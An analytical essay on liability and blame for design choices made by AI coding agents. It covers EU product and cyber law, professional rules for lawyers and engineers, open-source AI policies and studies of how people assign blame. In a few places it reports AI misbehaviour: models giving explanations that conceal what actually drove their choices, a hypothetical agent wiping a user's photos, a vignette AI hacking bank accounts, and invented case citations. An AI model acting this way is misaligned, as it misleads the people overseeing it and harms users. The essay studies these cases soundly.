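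Under both these terms and an "as is" licence, the user bears the risk of error, but some AI terms go further. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them, which means covering the cost of certain claims against the provider. The Apache License has no such requirement for someone who merely uses Log4j. Volunteers who give their work away also have a better reason to disclaim liability than companies that charge for a product and can spread the cost of errors across their customers. This difference is part of the economic case for provider liability. OpenAI, by contrast, indemnifies enterprise customers against certain claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

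Ownership also differs between a library and AI output. Log4j's contributors keep their copyright and permit others to use the code, so nobody mistakes an integrator for its author. An AI provider passes its rights in the output to the user, which makes the code look like the user's own work. But the conference organiser can own the code without having chosen single-blind review.

Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating everything an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, no matter how much of it was unsupervised. This made sense when the tools suggested a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject. It is less convincing when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes, which are harder for the user to check. Providers also rarely show these obligations in the product, so a user may see them only when opening an account. Farrag and Saber have since mapped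 such terms against the controls that products give their users.

### Checking components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under Article 13, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including free open-source ones. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to whoever maintains the component, fix it in their own product and share any fix they have written. They must also keep handling vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. People who contribute code to an open-source project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act. The Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

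A company that sold an app for managing conferences would have to comply with the Act. The organiser's own page probably falls outside it, because the Act covers products supplied commercially and excludes websites that don't support such a product.

It's debatable whether generated code counts as a third-party component, since it did not exist before the user asked for it. The company has to make the whole product secure either way. But the Act's preamble lists four ways to check a component, and most of them do not work for generated code:

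| Check | A library such as Log4j | Code that an agent wrote for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Has its manufacturer shown that it complies with the Act? | Only if someone supplies it commercially | Nobody has assessed it as a separate product |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | The release history shows this | It has no releases |
| Does a public database list vulnerabilities in it? | Anyone can search by name and version | It has no name or version to search for |
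| Does it pass additional security tests? | The integrator can run them | The user can run them |

That leaves testing, but the developers of Log4j believed automated tests would not have caught its flaw. A company relying on generated code would therefore also need people to review the design, much as it would for code its own staff wrote.

### Liability for unsafe products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, applies after someone suffers harm. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is defective if it lacks the safety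 that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider its cybersecurity and the effects of updates.

This test does not depend on what anyone specified. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write the control program for an electric heater, and the agent sets no upper limit on the temperature. If the heater starts a fire, the company can't defend itself by saying its request never mentioned a limit. The law imposes safety requirements even when the user leaves them out, so a design decision that nobody noticed can make a product defective.

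The heater's maker would also answer for an open-source library it had built in. Volunteers who supply free software outside commercial activity are not liable under the Directive, but a manufacturer that puts their software into a commercial product can be. A hacker's exploitation of the fault does not excuse the manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

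The AI provider's liability is less clear. The Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so a provider could be liable if its defective coding agent wiped a customer's family photos while running commands on her laptop. Its liability for code in someone else's heater is harder to determine. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* notes that the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product. However, the Directive's preamble counts "mere source code" as information, not a product. The provider could argue that it supplied only source code, and the injured person could reply that the code did its damage by running inside the heater.

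No court could have settled this yet, because the new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, and many legal guides still do, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. That could matter for AI products that providers update every few weeks.

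Member states must write the Directive into national law, and many were slow. Mondaq reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation, while ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation on similar rules in October 2026.

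### What a contract can exclude

Under the Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. A cap like the one in Anthropic's terms would therefore not reduce what the owner of the wiped photos could recover if she proved her claim. Someone hurt by the heater would probably never have agreed to any AI provider's terms.

Contracts matter more for losses that the Directive does not cover. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for lost data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either. A company that loses money because of bad generated code would therefore rely on its contract with the provider and on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew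 it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

A contract can also settle which company ultimately bears the cost. If an injured person recovered money from a provider, an indemnity could let the provider reclaim it from the user, as far as national law allowed. The injured person would still be compensated, but the company that made the agent might end up paying nothing.

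The Directive would do little for the junior author whose name a reviewer could see. She lost privacy and perhaps a fair review, and the page was not unsafe in the Directive's sense. She might have a claim under data-protection law or based on the learned society's promise of anonymity, but neither claim would depend on whether the code was treated as a third-party library.

### Code with only one user

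An integrator who uses a library benefits from its other users, some of whom find and report its faults. The Alibaba engineer's report helped companies that had never heard of him. Nobody outside the conference has a reason to inspect the organiser's access-control code, and if someone did find a fault in it, no maintainer would send the organiser a new version. He now has to maintain the code himself, and he may not have the skill.

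This advantage is easy to overstate, since the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j went unreported for eight years even though the library had an enormous number of users. Attackers also have less to gain from code that only one organisation runs. Log4Shell was so dangerous partly because one method of attack worked against thousands of products. But if a model tends to give the same flawed answer to similar requests, the flaw could spread just as widely. It would also be harder to trace, because each copy might look a little different and a list of a product's components would not reveal it.

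Treude proposes that tools record the prompts, the agent's actions and the model version behind each change. This record would help users investigate faults in generated code, but they would still have no one else to repair them.

The single-blind page also shows how users improve a library's design. An established package for running conferences would probably have had a setting for the type of review, because earlier organisers would have asked for one. If the organiser had installed such a package, he would have seen that there was a choice. The agent wrote its code for his request alone, so no earlier user had come across the problem.

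### The model as the component

Perhaps the model, rather than the code it wrote, should be compared with a library. Like a library, it has a maintainer (the provider), numbered versions and many users. On this view, the organiser relied on a model that tends to choose single-blind review, and the provider should answer for that tendency. This view has some merit, because a provider that sees thousands of similar requests can notice a recurring choice more easily than any one user can. The provider could then publish a warning or train the agent to ask the user.

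The argument works best for products that call a model while they run. If the conference page sent each paper to a model to pick its reviewers, the model would be a working part of the page, and the organiser might fix a fault by switching to a better version. The access-control code is different because the finished page contains no model, so the model is closer to a tool used to make the page than to a part of it. A new version of the model would not change the existing page, and having it write the page again would produce new code with its own unrequested choices.

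Treating the model as the component also leaves out the integrator's first job, choosing components, which coding agents often do themselves. An agent that has to add access control might install a real library with maintainers, a licence and a history of updates. The usual checks would work on that library, but the organiser might not know it was there, just as many companies did not know they were running Log4j. The agent would have compared the options and picked one for him, which is work a software company would normally give to an employee.

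## Who answers if the system is treated as an intern?

If a coding agent is like an intern, its supervisor answers for the work even though the agent made some of the choices. Supervisors leave some details of a task to an intern and expect the intern to settle them sensibly. The comparison therefore implies that a coding agent has discretion, meaning room to choose between options that its instructions allow. The comparisons with a compiler and a library leave this out. On this view, the agent chose single-blind review, and the conference organiser has to answer for leaving that choice to it and for how he checked the result.

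An intern can also show poor judgement while following every instruction, which a compiler or a library can't. Suppose he builds a page that hides reviewers' names from authors, but never asks which kind of blind review the conference uses. The page matches the request, but he should have seen that the choice was not his to make.

Programmers often make similar comparisons. *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), a post on the ploeh blog, describes a possible arrangement in which coding agents are team members and the writer is their technical lead. Kellogg, in *AI Didn't Write That Bug*, compares the user to an engineering manager, who typically writes no code but takes responsibility for everything the team produces. His rule for commits, which are recorded changes to a program's code, is "If your name is on the commit, then you did it". The rule identifies who must answer for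 the code but doesn't explain why.

### Why a supervisor answers for someone else's work

Suppose the learned society had hired an intern to build the conference page. The society employs him, the organiser supervises him, and the programme chair is in charge of the review policy. Each might have to answer for the page, for a different reason.

The society could face vicarious liability, which generally makes an employer compensate people for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and can insure against its risks. The organiser, who only supervises the intern, does not bear this liability. The society is vicariously liable only if the intern committed a legal wrong, such as negligence.

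The organiser could be at fault for careless supervision. He might have given the task to someone unfit for it, explained it badly or failed to check the work. This fault is his own, so he is not to blame if he did everything a careful supervisor would have done.

The programme chair answers for the review policy because overseeing it is her job, whoever does the work. If the policy turns out to be wrong, she owes the authors an explanation and has to correct it, even if she delegated the task sensibly. Whether she also deserves a penalty depends on whether her job requires her to achieve a result or only to take reasonable care.

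| Ground | Who answers | If everyone supervised carefully | If a coding agent replaces the intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The society | It still pays if the intern committed a legal wrong | The ground disappears, because software can't commit a legal wrong |
| Careless supervision | The organiser | He is not at fault | Nothing changes |
| Duties of an office | The programme chair | She must still explain the policy and correct it | Nothing changes |

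Replacing the intern with software can therefore leave an injured person worse off. If an intern negligently causes a loss that the law recognises, the victim can claim from the intern's employer, even if the employer supervised the intern well. If a coding agent causes the same loss and everyone was careful, the victim may have nobody to claim from unless product liability applies or a court, applying a separate legal test, treats the vendor as the customer's agent.

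*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, a 2019 report by an expert group advising the European Commission, proposed closing this gap. The group recommended that anyone who uses an autonomous system as they would use a human helper be liable for it as they would be for the helper. It suggested that, until the technology outperforms human helpers, courts use the standard for those helpers to decide whether the software performed badly enough to count as having done wrong.

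### Lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form. Rule 5.3 covers help from people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. A lawyer who supervises them must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is consistent with the lawyer's own professional duties. The lawyer is responsible for their misconduct if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A lawyer who took reasonable precautions and knew nothing of a paralegal's misconduct has not broken the rule.

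The ABA's ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, law firm managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow their professional duties when they use it. This supervision applies to the people who use the software. The Florida Bar compared AI to an assistant more directly in Opinion 24-1, issued the same year. It acknowledged that its version of Rule 5.3 defines an assistant as a person, but found many of the same standards useful for AI.

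Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and checked the results by hand. But she can't rely on the tool alone to advise clients or do other work that needs her judgement. A supervisor might treat a trusted paralegal in much the same way.

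Courts have been stricter about documents that lawyers file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. The signer has this duty no matter who wrote the text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the resulting brief, which cited court decisions that didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

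In two later cases, the courts distinguished more clearly between the people involved. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's AI system to add citations to a motion, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. The court fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, because their signatures were on a motion they had not checked. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three of them, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although only one had used ChatGPT. She did not sanction their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse, but those steps did not excuse the lawyers whose names were on the motions.

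Courts have dealt with hundreds of filings that contained invented material, according to a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. These are slips rather than design decisions, since anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. An AI system that drafts a brief and leaves out a respectable argument would be a closer parallel to a design decision. The lawyer who signed the brief would still answer to her client for the omission, but nobody could find it by checking the citations.

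### Engineers

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on plans to show that she takes responsibility for them. She may seal only work that was under her "responsible charge", which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines as active engagement in the work from conception to completion. She must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing a finished design is not enough if she wasn't involved in developing it.

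NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied this standard to AI in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer whose usual reviewer had retired used AI software to draft a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. He checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the design only a cursory look. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

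The board accepted the engineer's review of the report, likening it to checking an intern's draft, but faulted him for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It judged his handling of the design unethical because he had not kept responsible charge before sealing the plans. The board considered using AI responsibly to be much like directing an intern to solve a problem. An engineer sets guidelines and constraints beforehand, questions the result, and accepts it only once he understands it and it meets both his own standards and the profession's.

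The missing safety features were slips, since the regulations already required them. But responsible charge also covers design decisions, because it concerns who made the engineering decisions as well as whether the result contains errors. By this standard the conference organiser failed before he skimmed the plan, because he set no constraints on who should see what, and even reading the finished plan carefully would not have been enough. The standard is demanding, and it is hard to say what involvement "from conception to completion" means when software produces a complete design in minutes.

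NSPE's board treated AI as an intern only some of the time. In its discussion, it reasoned that the software had shaped the work so much that the engineer should have disclosed its use, under a rule about giving credit to contributors. In its conclusions, it compared AI to other design software and found no duty to disclose unless the contract required it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors calls AI software a tool that its licensees may use, but defines it as capable of "decision making". Both boards leave the licensed engineer in charge, so neither has much need to decide which comparison is right.

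### Open-source projects

The Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM accept code from thousands of outside contributors, and both have written rules about AI. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The human who submits it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The document's procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs resembles instructions to a new recruit. The assistant must try to reproduce a bug, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not build or test, and it must never send anything itself.

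The kernel's maintainers agreed on the principle of human accountability at a summit in 2025, and the document came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An earlier version of the document also asked contributors to name the AI system in an "Assisted-by" tag. Developers had disagreed over when to require disclosure. LWN reports that one suggested requiring it whenever AI creates an algorithm for the contributor, so disclosure would have depended on what the software itself had devised.

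Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the kernel project was dropping the tag by October 2026. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered critics by comparing AI with compilers, assemblers and text editors. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he also opposes a ban on AI coding tools. Contributors must still answer for their patches, so they keep a supervisor's duties even though Torvalds calls AI a tool.

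LLVM still asks contributors to label substantial AI-generated content. Under its policy, the contributor is always the author and must read everything before requesting review and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, except for one program that maintains certain build files. The project adopted the policy after a rise in low-quality AI-assisted submissions during 2025, according to the note introducing it, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

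These projects enforce answerability quite directly. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. If a reviewer asks why a patch handles a case in a certain way, "the agent chose it" isn't an acceptable answer. The contributor has to find a good reason for the choice or change it, and takes responsibility for the choice by defending it. As with derived requirements in aviation software, this works only for design decisions that somebody notices.

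### Where a coding agent differs from an intern

An intern who does careless work can lose his job or a good reference. Nothing comparable happens to a coding agent. The user can cancel a subscription and the provider can retrain the model, but there is no good evidence that current systems fear either outcome as a person fears disgrace. The ploeh blog argues that blame will fall on the engineer who used a language model, because nobody can hold the model accountable. It cites James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. But Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy, so his case doesn't show that a court would imprison an engineer for a choice he never noticed.

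Whether a coding agent learns from criticism depends partly on how its makers build it. It can usually correct a mistake within a conversation once the user points it out, but later conversations may start afresh unless the product stores the correction. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) notes that developers now keep instruction files for agents alongside their code, and that some providers offer modes that retain context between sessions. The organiser could write a standing instruction telling the agent to ask him before setting any review policy. An intern blamed for the single-blind page would probably also ask whether authors should see reviewers' scores. An agent might make the same connection, but one user's complaint does not normally change the model itself.

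A supervisor can ask an intern why he chose single-blind review. A coding agent will also give a reason if asked, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and explained their answers without mentioning the pattern. People also misreport their motives, and a user can judge a justification on its merits wherever it came from. But an invented reason won't help the user predict the agent's next choice. A log of the options the agent considered would be more useful, and a provider could build one.

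Speed is a more practical difference. An intern might spend a week on the access-control page and mention the review policy in that time, while an agent can finish the page before its user has thought about the policy. LLVM's maintainers complain that AI shifts effort from the person who writes the code to the people who review it. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, recommends treating AI code like other people's code and running it to see whether it works, but he warns that its good variable names and convincing comments can make a reviewer less careful. An intern's clumsy writing often shows the supervisor where to look more closely. Providers could slow agents down by making them work in small steps and wait for approval, though this doesn't settle how much users notice when they review the work.

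An intern eventually gets a licence or a maintainer's role and takes on some of the responsibility. This is part of why people put up with supervising beginners. LLVM's maintainers used to review almost any newcomer's change because the newcomer might stay. They now forbid the use of AI on "good first issues", the easy tasks reserved for learning. In their view, passing a reviewer's comments to a language model "doesn't help anyone grow". Under the rules of the kernel, LLVM and NSPE, even a much better future model would take on none of the human's responsibility. Better engineering alone would not change this, because these institutions admit only people to positions of responsibility.

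### When the system knows more than its supervisor

An intern's supervisor usually knows more about the work than the intern does, but many users of coding agents, including the organiser and sometimes junior programmers, could not have written the code they receive. Kellogg worries that AI puts junior engineers into management roles without any support.

Feng and colleagues studied this with 20 software engineers. They interviewed five seniors to design a realistic debugging task, gave it to ten juniors with the coding agent Cursor, and had five other seniors review the juniors' code and prompts. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied too heavily on the agent or had little intuition to guide them when correcting its mistakes, while seniors used AI more selectively. Employers' policies and default settings also limited how much control engineers had, regardless of their own preferences.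 The study is small and exploratory, but it suggests that an employer who gives a junior a powerful agent and no help may be guilty of careless supervision too.

Professions mostly deal with this problem by forbidding people to sign or submit work they don't understand. Under NSPE's code, engineers may not sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, and kernel contributors may not submit code they can't defend. These rules make sense where a trained person is available, but they would stop the organiser from using a coding agent unless he hired a programmer to check its work.

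Kellogg's comparison with a manager fits better in one respect, since managers often lead people who know more than they do. A good manager of experts sets goals, asks where the risks are and arranges for other experts to check the work. But she can rely on her staff because they are answerable themselves. If a senior engineer hides a problem from her, the engineer takes most of the blame. The user of a coding agent has nobody below him who is answerable in this way.

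The organiser is more like a client who commissions an expert. Clients are generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, and they aren't expected to check technical work they don't understand. The expert must use professional skill and, in some fields, tell the client about the alternatives. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. A similar test would suit design decisions. Under it, a consultant building the conference page would have to ask about blind review but could name the variables as she liked.

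This comparison also divides the work sensibly. The organiser is a client where the code is concerned, since the agent may know far more than he does about writing access controls. But he knows what his conference promised its authors, so he is the better judge of the review policy. A human expert would have explained the options and left that choice to him. If she had said nothing, the failure would have been mainly hers. A coding agent can't owe him that duty, and the provider's terms make him responsible for checking the output, so he depends on expert work that no expert answers for.

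## Does calling the system a tool or an agent change whom people blame?

Courts and professional bodies mostly hold a human responsible, whatever they call the software. But when members of the public read that an AI system acted on its own, they tend to put more responsibility on the system and less on the person who used it. This matters for design decisions because jurors, customers and managers often know what happened only from someone else's description.

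Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating the people and machines in them. Researchers usually give each group a different version and compare the ratings.

### One artwork, two descriptions

In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning system, for $432,500, after estimating its value at $10,000. Obvious, a Paris collective, had selected, printed and marketed the image, and it kept all the money. It had apparently used code adapted from the work of a young programmer, Robbie Barrat. Christie's, however, announced that an algorithm had created the portrait.

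Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment on the sale. One group read about an artist who used an AI system as a tool, and another read about an AI artist that created the work itself. Participants rated how responsible the AI and four human parties were: the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the algorithm learned from. They also divided $400,000 among the humans, either as a reward for a successful sale or as a fine for breaking copyright law.

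The test statistics imply a sample of about 320 people. Compared with the tool description, the agent description lowered ratings of the artist's responsibility by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). It raised the technologist's ratings by about the same amount and the AI's by about 0.3. The shares of money changed more, with the artist's falling by about 0.6 standard deviations and the technologist's rising by about 0.5. These effects are small to moderate, and both groups still held the artist more responsible than any other human.

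The agent description therefore moved responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it. But the agent version gave the AI human-like traits and also had it act independently, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell which of these caused the shift.

### The label and the behaviour

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) came closer to testing the label alone. Its vignettes described a driver at a junction in poor visibility while another car approached with right of way. An AI assistant, either switched on or inactive, could warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants in the main study read either that the cars crashed or that they did not, and rated their agreement with statements about responsibility from −100 to 100.

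After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant's rating was 47 points higher. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. The researchers then removed the AI label and gave similar stories about an ordinary warning device to 194 other people. Switching this device on changed the driver's rating by 17 points and the device's by 14, but neither change was statistically significant in their model. Participants described both the AI assistant and the ordinary device as tools.

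Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI assistant but not with an ordinary instrument. The evidence that people hold the AI itself responsible is fairly strong. The evidence that an AI reduces the driver's responsibility more than an instrument does is weaker, because a drop of 28 points is not clearly different from one of 17, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two devices. Even with the AI switched on, participants held the driver far more responsible for the crash than the AI.

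*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that varied what the AI did. In the scenario, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks into bank accounts. Three groups of 52 to 56 people from the UK and US read versions that differed in who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the hacking. They rated blame from 0 to 100.

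| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The middle version is the closest to a design decision, because the user asked for a result and the AI chose how to get it. People blamed the user 37 points less in that version than when he had ordered the hacking. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. This suggests that people care a good deal about who chose the method.

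The conference organiser might not get the same leniency, though, because single-blind review is a normal practice, whereas hacking a bank is a crime. Participants who explained their ratings often mentioned the AI's autonomy, but also that it had broken a norm or must have foreseen the harm. A story about an unwelcome but lawful choice might produce a smaller shift.

In later versions, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm and the user a smaller cause than before, but they did not reduce the AI's share. This fits the art experiment, where the technologist's responsibility rose as the artist's fell. Results therefore depend on whom the researchers include, and a story that leaves out the developer may make the user look more responsible than a full account would.

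### Alone, with a machine or with a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It covers four studies with 1,801 participants in total. When a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was at fault, people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human. The effect held even when participants imagined themselves as the human in the team.

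The findings mostly don't conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had AI help with one whose assistant was inactive, and the help reduced the driver's responsibility. The team studies compared an AI partner with a human partner, who can take a much larger share of the blame. They attribute this difference to people seeing the AI as less autonomous than a human teammate. So a user may be able to pass some blame to a coding agent, but less than he could pass to an intern.

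### Credit takes effort, blame only carelessness

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that a user of AI-generated text can deserve full blame for a bad result and little credit for a good one. A person normally has to show effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, to deserve credit, but can deserve blame just for being careless. A language model removes much of the effort, and its user can still be just as careless.

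*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. Participants read a story in which Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin wrote the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turns out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

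| Country | Credit with a standard model, compared with writing by hand | Blame with a standard model, compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| US | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher (not significant) |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower (not significant) |

Singapore is missing from the table because a programming error spoiled the handwritten condition there. In the other three countries, Robin received less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand, but blame did not fall reliably. One American participant wrote: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." With the personalised model, Robin regained much of the credit in the UK and US, and in Singapore received nearly 18 points more than with the standard one. In China the difference was small and not significant. Some participants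 explained that the personalised text drew on Robin's own earlier work.

Participants also gave more blame than credit overall. But Earp and colleagues doubt that the two scales are comparable, so the differences within each column are better evidence.

Robin behaved much like the organiser, who skimmed a plan and put the page into use. If the pattern carries over to software, the organiser would get little credit for a page that worked well and the usual blame for one that didn't. But the asymmetry depends on Robin having been careless. Anyone who reads a post before publishing it has a chance to spot disinformation, whereas the organiser would have had to notice something missing from the plan. Porsdam Mann and colleagues give no reason to blame a user who checked carefully and still missed a design choice.

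### What participants mean by "responsible"

If participants have only causal responsibility in mind when they rate a machine, a high rating for an AI system says little about blame.

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked about eight kinds of responsibility separately. They described real defendants from Florida to participants and said that either an AI program or a human judge had given advice on bail. In a second study, the program or the judge made the decision. About 200 people took part in each study, and each judged eight cases on a scale from −3 to 3.

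Participants rated the humans at least 0.2 points higher than the AI on responsibility for the task itself, including the authority and skill to carry it out. Their ratings of humans and AI did not differ reliably on causing the outcome, blame or the duty to pay compensation. Of all the kinds of responsibility, they agreed most strongly that both should justify their decisions. They apparently expected the AI to explain its decisions even though they did not regard the task as fully its own.

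The similar ratings for compensation are hard to take literally, since the program owns nothing it could pay with. Participants also gave the human judges low ratings, perhaps because they thought the court or the state should pay. They rated only the adviser, never the judge who followed the advice, so the study can't show whether people blame the judge less when they blame the program.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot "knew" something. Its 513 participants read that Jarvis, described as an employee, a company or a robot, had spread a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether rain prevented serious harm. Participants rated blame on a seven-point scale, and blamed Jarvis much more if Jarvis knew. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation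 in blame not explained by the other factors, while the type of agent explained only about 4%.

Participants could also say that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or put "knew" in quotation marks. They did not favor these cautious versions more for the robot than for the human. Stuart and Kneer take this as evidence that participants did not mean "knew" merely metaphorically when they applied it to the robot. But participants had read in the story that Jarvis knew, so they may just have been repeating that.

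Participants blamed the robot less than the human when people fell ill. They also blamed it less than the robot whose fertiliser the rain had washed away, though this second difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it did not. The researchers favour the explanation that when harm occurs, people look for a human who is "really" responsible. This is a guess, because they did not ask participants about any such human.

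### Where the blame goes when the AI can't bear it

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people divide fault when they can no longer assign any to the AI. The researchers taught 199 American mock jurors the legal idea of fault and had each judge two of four accidental harms involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

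At first, 36% of the mock jurors gave the AI some of the fault. A legal instruction then ruled this out. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated, some of that fault went to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. No comparison group answered twice without the instruction, so some jurors may just have changed their minds.

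Even a small shift of blame towards the victim can cost her a lot of money. Suppose she has lost $100,000 and the jury finds her 1% at fault. Comparative negligence reduces her compensation in proportion to her fault, so she can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which some American states keep, she recovers nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim collect all the compensation due to her from any one of the parties at fault when someone deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care.

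### Designers and programmers

The 2026 experiments support two earlier findings, that people blame AI systems and that they blame a user less when the system chose the means. But neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues repeated the art experiment's comparison of two descriptions of the system, and their stories are not about engineering design. Participants also judged written stories rather than working systems, so their answers depend on their beliefs about AI, which may change as they use it more.

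Evidence from people who build software is less controlled but more directly relevant. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described using language models as tools and as teammates. Thinking of a model as a teammate suited brainstorming, where nothing was final. In other tasks, it made them unsure who was responsible for an error. One user experience researcher said that with a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some participants delayed or avoided using capable systems because they couldn't establish who would be accountable.

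Programmers also name AI tools in code comments. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which developers admit that AI-related code needs more work, such as "TODO fix this ChatGPT created code." Such a comment attributes the code to the tool but leaves the developer or a colleague to fix it. Poor design was the most common problem, with 33 comments. The sample includes only problems that developers noticed and wrote down, so it can't show how often they blame AI or how many design decisions they miss.

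### From ratings to desert

These experiments can show that a description changes people's judgements, and roughly by how much, but not who deserves blame. If two descriptions of exactly the same events lead people to blame the user by different amounts, at least one of the judgements is mistaken, and we can't tell which from the ratings. If the events themselves differ, for example because the user chooses to hack a bank in one description and the AI chooses to in the other, both judgements may be reasonable. Showing that they are still requires an argument that the difference matters morally.

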